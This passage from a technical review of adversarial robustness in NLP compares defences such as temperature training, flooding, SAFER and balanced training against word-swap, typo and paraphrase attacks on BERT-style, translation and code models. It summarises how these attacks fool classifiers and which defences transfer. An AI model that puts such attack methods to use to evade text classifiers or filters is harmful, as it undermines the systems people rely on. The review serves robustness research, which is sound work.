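| PGD | 8.7 | 34.3 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 31.8 |
| Fixed temperature of 10 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
| Entropy-based temperature | 43.3 | 53.3 |

On these figures, embedding-space training is nearly useless and temperature solves a large part of the problem. Nearly all of the gain comes from the high temperature. The entropy term can't contribute much because, with two labels, H(p) is at most about 0.7, which keeps the temperature between 10 and roughly 10.35.

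Wang and Lin ran both attacks with TextAttack's default settings and describe no rescaling at test time, although they cite the paper that recommends it. They attribute the gain to correcting the model's overconfidence. But high-temperature training on its own tends to increase overconfidence, which rescaling at test time corrects for.

The closest comparison suggests that most of the gain is not real. Raina and colleagues trained BERT on Rotten Tomatoes at the same temperature of 10 and rescaled it before the attack. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.0% to 25.9%. On the same dataset, Wang and Lin report a rise from 3.9% to 35.3% for the fixed temperature. The undefended models are already 17 points apart, so the two experiments must differ in other ways, and one gain cannot simply be subtracted from the other. Until someone repeats the test with rescaling, the 43.3% is not evidence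 that temperature training is five times as effective as PGD.

Wang and Lin also cite how many times an attack has to query the model. For BERT on SST-2, TextFooler's average rose from 90 to 148 queries with the fixed temperature. The increase isn't conclusive, since an attack that gets no useful guidance also makes more queries.

### The dispute over Flooding-X

Researchers also disagree about whether flooding, which keeps the training loss from settling below a chosen level, works as a defence without adversarial training. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that plain flooding raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 10.8% to 26.4%, and that the paper's improved method raised it to 34.9%, compared with only 16.6% for PGD.

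Flooding-X adds a way to choose the flood level, which matters because even a small change in the level had a large effect on robustness. The method measures whether an update that helps the model on one batch of texts also helps on other batches. When updates start to conflict, it treats this as a sign of overfitting and uses the training loss at that point as a guide to the level.

Zhu and Rao could not reproduce the benefit of flooding. BERT scored 7.0% under TextFooler without flooding, and 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1% with plain flooding at three levels. Wang and Lin also conclude that Flooding-X performs poorly. In their tests on SST-2, it lowered the scores of RoBERTa and DeBERTa under TextFooler, but it raised BERT's from 6.6% to 11.6%, a better result than PGD or FreeLB gave.

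The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained for ten passes over 67,000 sentences, and robustness rose steeply only from the seventh pass. Wang and Lin trained for four passes over 6,920 sentences, so their model processed about one twenty-fourth as many examples. Flooding has no effect until the loss reaches the chosen level, so it may barely have taken effect in the shorter training.

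Overconfidence seems a less likely explanation, because flooding is designed to keep the loss away from zero. But Liu and colleagues don't report a rescaled test either. Repeating the long training and then attacking the rescaled model would show whether the original gain was real.

### Which cross-attack results hold up

Raina and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence of partial transfer. They trained models on DeepWordBug's typos and then tested them on three word-swapping attacks. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes after rescaling, averaged over three training runs.

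| Attack | Ordinary training | DeepWordBug training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| PWWS | 20.5 | 26.0 | 5.5 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 22.4 | 4.6 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 34.7 | 3.3 |

The gain against the other attacks was a fifth to a third of the gain against DeepWordBug. Extreme confidence can't explain this, because rescaling barely changed the scores. The pattern also matches the TextAttack grid, where typo training gave an LSTM some protection against TextFooler and BAE.

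On a dataset of tweets sorted by emotion, the same kind of training raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 8.3% to 29.5% but slightly lowered it under TextFooler and PWWS. These scores come from the normal test, where overconfidence in the hardened model would have made its scores too high, so overconfidence can't explain the drops under TextFooler and PWWS.

Ivgi and Berant's finding that protection carries over from one search to another also looks sound. Their rewordings were mostly valid, and online TextFooler training helped on IMDB against random rewordings, a search that isn't guided by the model's confidence.

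Li and colleagues' experiment with two synonym lists holds up fairly well because voting did not inflate the scores and the attackers used the same list in both conditions. A defender who uses that list too may also learn to ignore its false synonyms. This would exaggerate the loss when the lists differ, but probably not by much when the task is identifying a news item's topic.

The A2T results are less secure. Wrong labels may have understated transfer to the language-model variant, and a weak search may have overstated transfer to PSO. Li and colleagues left PSO out of their benchmark because it was slow and performed poorly with a limited number of queries. This is further reason to doubt A2T's most impressive result, the fall in PSO's success on IMDB.

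FreeLB++ also needs retesting, because its large gains are evidence against the view that BERT's architecture and pretraining limited earlier models. Li and colleagues published those gains three years before the work on rescaling. Raina and colleagues found that ordinary FreeLB keeps its gains when rescaled, but they did not test FreeLB++, which uses a wider region.

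## Whether training on more kinds of rewording carries over to new kinds

The three explanations lead to different predictions about how well a model trained on several kinds of rewording will perform on a kind left out of its training.

If models mainly learn the marks of an attack, training on typos and synonyms teaches them to spot typos and odd synonyms, which doesn't help with a sentence whose clauses have been reordered. Adding more kinds of rewording to the training data wouldn't help either, unless one of them happened to leave marks similar to those of the new kind. If transfer is weak because training covers too few kinds, the gain on a new kind should grow as more are added, especially ones close to it. If the model itself is the limit, training on several kinds together should make it less robust to each than training on that kind alone, and this loss should shrink in a larger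 or better pretrained model.

In practice the predictions overlap somewhat. Variety can stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Wang and Bansal's question-answering model, for example, stopped relying on a distractor's position once the positions varied. A gain that appears only with many kinds of rewording would therefore fit the marks explanation too. Adding kinds to a training mixture also tends to change how much text of each kind it contains.

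### Spelling noise in machine translation

The clearest tests that leave one kind of change out of training come from machine translation, and they use spelling noise rather than paraphrase. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained models to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their main model uses a convolutional network to build each word's vector from its letters.

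They used three broad kinds of noise. Scrambling puts all the letters of a word in random order, so "noise" may become "iones". Keyboard typos replace one letter per word with a neighbouring key, as in "noide". Natural errors are misspellings that people made, mostly in Wikipedia articles and learners' essays. None of this noise is produced by searching for changes that make the model fail.

The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches a human one. Each cell lists three scores: after training on clean text, on the other two kinds of noise, and on the tested kind alone.

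| Test noise | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling | 1.7 / 1.5 / 39.7 | 1.0 / 1.5 / 33.6 | 1.5 / 1.4 / 23.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 8.3 / 6.7 / 38.9 | 6.4 / 4.8 / 33.3 | 7.1 / 5.9 / 22.8 |
| Natural errors | 17.4 / 18.7 / 36.0 | 14.0 / 15.6 / 34.6 | 10.2 / 8.7 / 21.6 |

Training on two kinds of rewording changed the score on the third by less than 2 points in all nine cases, and the score fell in six of them. Training on the third kind itself added between 11 and 38 points.

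The network's weights suggest that the marks explanation is wrong here, even though this result seems to support it. Belinkov and Bisk examined the network's filters, each of which reads six letters at a time. After training on scrambled words, the weights within a filter were nearly equal, so the filter roughly added up the letters and ignored their order. This is a real invariance, but it doesn't help with a typo that introduces a new letter. A model can therefore fail completely on a kind left out of training without having learned any mark.

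Belinkov and Bisk's results for swaps of two neighbouring letters, a milder form of scrambling, also favour the coverage explanation. Training on full scrambling raised the French score on swaps from 10.5 to 39.5, but training on swaps raised the score on full scrambling only from 1.7 to 2.7. Swaps are a small subset of the possible scrambles, so the protection extended to a kind of noise that the training set already contained.

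A French model trained on all three kinds scored 3 to 4 points lower on each than a model trained on that kind alone. But Belinkov and Bisk kept the training set the same size and picked one kind at random for each sentence, so the mixed model was trained on only a third as many examples of each kind, which could easily account for its lower scores.

A simpler model, which averages the vectors of a word's letters, scored between 24 and 31 in French on all three kinds after training on keyboard typos and natural errors, but below 4 when the mixture also included scrambled words. This drop was more likely due to a failed training run than to a conflict between the kinds. An average ignores order, so the model can't distinguish a scrambled word from the original, and adding scrambled text was equivalent to adding clean text.

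### Adding the missing kinds of typo

Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German natural errors and found that 32% were missing letters, but none of their artificial noise removed a letter. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues trained a Transformer on random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, each applied to about 10% of words, and used natural errors only for testing. At the highest rate of natural errors, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3 for German, from 11.5 to 19.4 for French and from 16.6 to 18.9 for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

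They also varied the mixture for German. The table gives the scores on natural errors.

| Training | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This kind alone | 17.4 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| The other three kinds | 15.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The average rises from 14.6 with one kind to 19.3 with three, as the coverage explanation predicts. The total amount of noise presumably rose too, since a single kind affected 10% of words and all four together affected 40%. But the amount of noise can't fully explain the results, because deletions alone did better than the other three kinds combined.

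The natural errors came from a new source, but some resembled the typos used in training. Random deletion, for example, also produces misspellings with one missing letter. The same training made no real difference when Karpukhin and colleagues tested it on Reddit posts, where the difficulties include slang, new words and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. Training on more kinds of typos helped with errors similar to those typos, but did little for other kinds of noise.

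### Whole-sentence paraphrases

The evidence for paraphrase is thinner. Iyyer and colleagues added SCPN's paraphrases to the training data and report that their models became more robust to changes of syntax, the kind of change they had trained on. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, rewrote questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, to make two test sets, and several models did significantly worse on both. They then trained a network to generate several paraphrases of each question and retrained the models on its output, aiming to make them more robust to paraphrased questions. These results show that paraphrase training can help with paraphrase, but not whether it helps with typos or word swaps.

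Back-translation is a better test because it rewords whole sentences, and two teams tried it against attacks that swap words. As described earlier, it gave BERT considerable protection on IMDB and much less elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that one kind of rewording can help against another. However, translating a sentence into German and back usually replaces several words with synonyms, so the two kinds overlap.

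### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Mixing kinds would be a poor remedy if resistance to one necessarily weakened resistance to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this can happen. Their simplest setting has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input made of one strong clue and d weak ones:

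$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Each weak clue is a random number whose average is shifted very slightly towards the label. Suppose d is 10,000, η is 0.02 and p₀ is 0.95. One weak clue alone barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200y with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

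A "spread-out" attacker can shift every number by up to 2η, here 0.04. This can't change the sign of x₀, but it is enough to make all the weak clues lean towards the wrong label. A "concentrated" attacker can make changes that add up to 2, which is enough to flip x₀ but barely changes the weak clues' sum of about 200.

A classifier that relies on x₀ is right 95% of the time under the spread-out attack and 5% under the concentrated one. One that relies on the sum is right 2.3% and 97.7% of the time, respectively. Each classifier's two accuracies add up to 100%, and the proof shows that this is true of every classifier.

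Take inputs whose strong clue points to +1 and whose weak clues point to −1. The spread-out attacker produces them from originals labelled +1, and the concentrated attacker produces them from originals labelled −1. The two sets of inputs have the same distribution, so a classifier answers +1 equally often on both. Call that probability p₊₋, and let p₋₊ be the probability of answering +1 when the clues point the other way round. The two accuracies are then

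$$A_{\text{spread}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}), \qquad A_{\text{conc}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-})$$

and their sum is 1. On average, no classifier can do better than guessing.

The conflict is much milder for real images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, networks trained on one kind of change scored 71.0% under the spread-out attack and 66.2% under the concentrated one. A network trained on whichever change was worse for each image scored 65.7% and 62.5%, respectively.

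The main step of the proof does not apply to valid rewordings. It requires two attacks that turn originals with opposite labels into the same input, which no model or person could label reliably. If typos and synonyms really preserve the meaning, the same text cannot be a rewording of both a favourable and an unfavourable review, unless the reviews were ambiguous to begin with. A perfect reader could therefore label text correctly after either kind of change. The spread-out attack also has no direct counterpart in text, because nobody can shift every word by a tiny amount, although embedding-space training does this to the vectors.

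Invalid rewordings bring the problem back. If an attack turns a negative review into "the acting is enthusiastic" and keeps the old label, the model has to label that sentence negative as an attacked text and positive as an ordinary review. A better model can't resolve this conflict. So if competition between kinds of rewording eases in larger models, that points to a limit of the smaller ones, and if it persists, bad labels are a possible cause.

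### The cost of too much invariance

A model could resist every rewording by giving the same answer to every text. Tests that use only rewordings would not expose this, so Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, added an attack that makes a small edit that should change the answer. The attack succeeds if the model's answer stays the same.

One of their examples is a pair of questions from QQP: "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" A fine-tuned BERT labels them duplicates with 92.2% confidence. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in the first question preserves its meaning, but BERT's label changes to "non-duplicate", with 92.3% confidence. Changing "difference" to "sameness" reverses the question, yet BERT still labels the pair duplicates, with 97.6% confidence. Both edits replace a single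 word, so training BERT to keep its label after any one-word change would correct the first error and reinforce the second.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and QQP for 15 passes with SAFER, the defence that randomly replaces words with their neighbours. Their synonym attack could replace any number of words with close neighbours in GloVe, which also supplied the training substitutes. Their antonym attack could replace one word with an opposite from WordNet, and they used it only on pairs where the swap was likely to change the right answer. Each cell below gives the success rates of the synonym and antonym attacks, in percent.

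| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 / 57.5 | 30.9 / 55.9 | 21.2 / 44.9 | 18.9 / 40.5 |
| A2T | 21.7 / 56.5 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 13.0 / 42.4 |
| SAFER | 10.6 / 63.3 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 4.9 / 46.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 / 34.3 | 27.5 / 33.0 | 15.7 / 16.2 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate by more than two-thirds but raised the antonym attack's by 5 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most 1.6 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of the increased vulnerability to the antonym attack.

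The paper's results don't show that A2T training also made models more vulnerable to antonyms, although its text says so. In three of the four columns, the antonym attack's success rate stayed within 2 points of the ordinary model's, and in the fourth it dropped by almost 9. A2T also protected less well against synonyms, so perhaps vulnerability to antonyms increases only when the trained invariance is very strong. SAFER's training may also have taught the mistake directly, because antonyms often lie close together in GloVe. The effect also depends on the edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation ("I can do it", "I can't do it"), SAFER increased the model's mistakes on QQP but made no significant difference on MNLI.

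Part of SAFER's apparent drawback may come from how the antonym attack is scored. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which implies that we should do something outdoors. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the sentence odd but leaves the implication intact. A model that keeps its answer is right, yet the attack still counts as a success. If SAFER made models more likely to keep their answers in such cases, its antonym figures would rise even though the models were answering correctly.

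Their own method, in the last row of the table, trains on both sorts of edit by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

Here x_s is the text x with words replaced by synonyms, x_a is x with a word replaced by an antonym, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The penalty is zero when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. Training with this penalty greatly reduced the antonym attack's success, but the models resisted synonym swaps less well than with SAFER. Both training and testing used WordNet antonyms, so the result is only weak evidence about other edits that change the meaning.

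Training on more kinds of rewording may therefore not be enough. It teaches a model which changes to ignore, but the model may also need examples of small changes that it must not ignore.

### Code models and other studies from 2026

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested code-writing language models on kinds of rewording left out of training. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming tasks and altered the instructions at three levels. Character changes were typos, swapped letters and changes of case. Word changes inserted or substituted synonyms or altered a word's inflection. Sentence changes were back-translation and shifts into the past or future tense.

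They report results across levels for one model, StarCoderBase-1B. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the model's first program passed all the tests. The problems come from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. The columns show what the fine-tuning instructions contained.

| Test instructions | Clean | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes | All three levels |
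|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character changes | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence changes | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

The model solved only 2% to 3% of the altered problems before any fine-tuning, so all the fine-tuned versions look much better by comparison. Fine-tuning on clean instructions is the fairer baseline, and it accounts for most of the improvement. Against that baseline, training on one level of change and testing on another lowered the score in four of six cases, by up to 3.2 points, and raised it by less than a point in the other two. Training on all three levels scored best on character changes and about the same as clean fine-tuning on word changes, but it left out no level that could be used to test whether robustness carries over to a new one.

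Liu and colleagues put more weight on relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses on altered instructions. This measure can overstate the benefit of training. After word-level training, the loss from character changes fell from 32.9% to 15.2% because the model's clean score dropped from 21.3% to 17.1%. The model solved almost the same share of the altered problems as before (14.5% against 14.3%). Attack success rates can mislead in the same way.

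Transfer between kinds of character change was slightly better. Training on swapped letters raised the score on instructions with altered case from 14.8% to 16.3%, the same score as training on altered case. But it lowered the score on typos from 17.5% to 15.4%. The test has only 161 problems, so a difference of 1.5 points is between two and three problems. None of these gains or losses means much on its own.

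These results give the coverage explanation little support, but they don't refute it. Nobody trained the model on two levels and tested it on the third, which would show whether gains grow with variety. The cross-level results also cover only one small model, so they can't show whether a larger model would carry more over, as Howe and colleagues found for some changes in where an attack places its tokens. The BERT spam filters described earlier fit the coverage explanation better, since they resisted unseen attacks much more when they had trained on other attacks of the same class.

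Two other studies from 2026 report broad robustness but don't show a test on a kind of alteration left out of training. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to write summaries that stay stable when the source text changes. The method divides each summary into segments, matches the segments of the original and altered versions, and penalizes the ones whose meaning drifts most. It was tested on typos combined with deleted words, on synonyms and on paraphrases. The transfer test changes the dataset instead of the kind of alteration. A model fine-tuned on news articles and tested on biomedical papers had a combined risk score of 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.33 for SMART.

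That score rewards too much invariance. It combines how far the summary's meaning shifts, how much its wording changes and how much its quality drops relative to the model's own result on clean text. A model that produced the same summary for every article would get zero, the best possible score, so the quality of the summaries on clean text matters as much as their stability.

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, trained a small network on top of a frozen BERT to give a sentence and its altered version similar vectors. Training and testing used the same three kinds of alteration, which were replacing words with synonyms, deleting words and masking words. Training altered 70% of the content words, while the tests altered between 10% and 90%. With 90% of the content words masked, the network's vectors identified the right original among 3,000 sentences 66% of the time, against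 about 16% for the best of the older methods, none of which had this training. This large gain carried over to a higher strength of alteration, but on a kind used in training. A sentence that has lost nine-tenths of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs has also usually lost its meaning. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that strong alterations may change the meaning, and they did not test whether the vectors help with any practical task.
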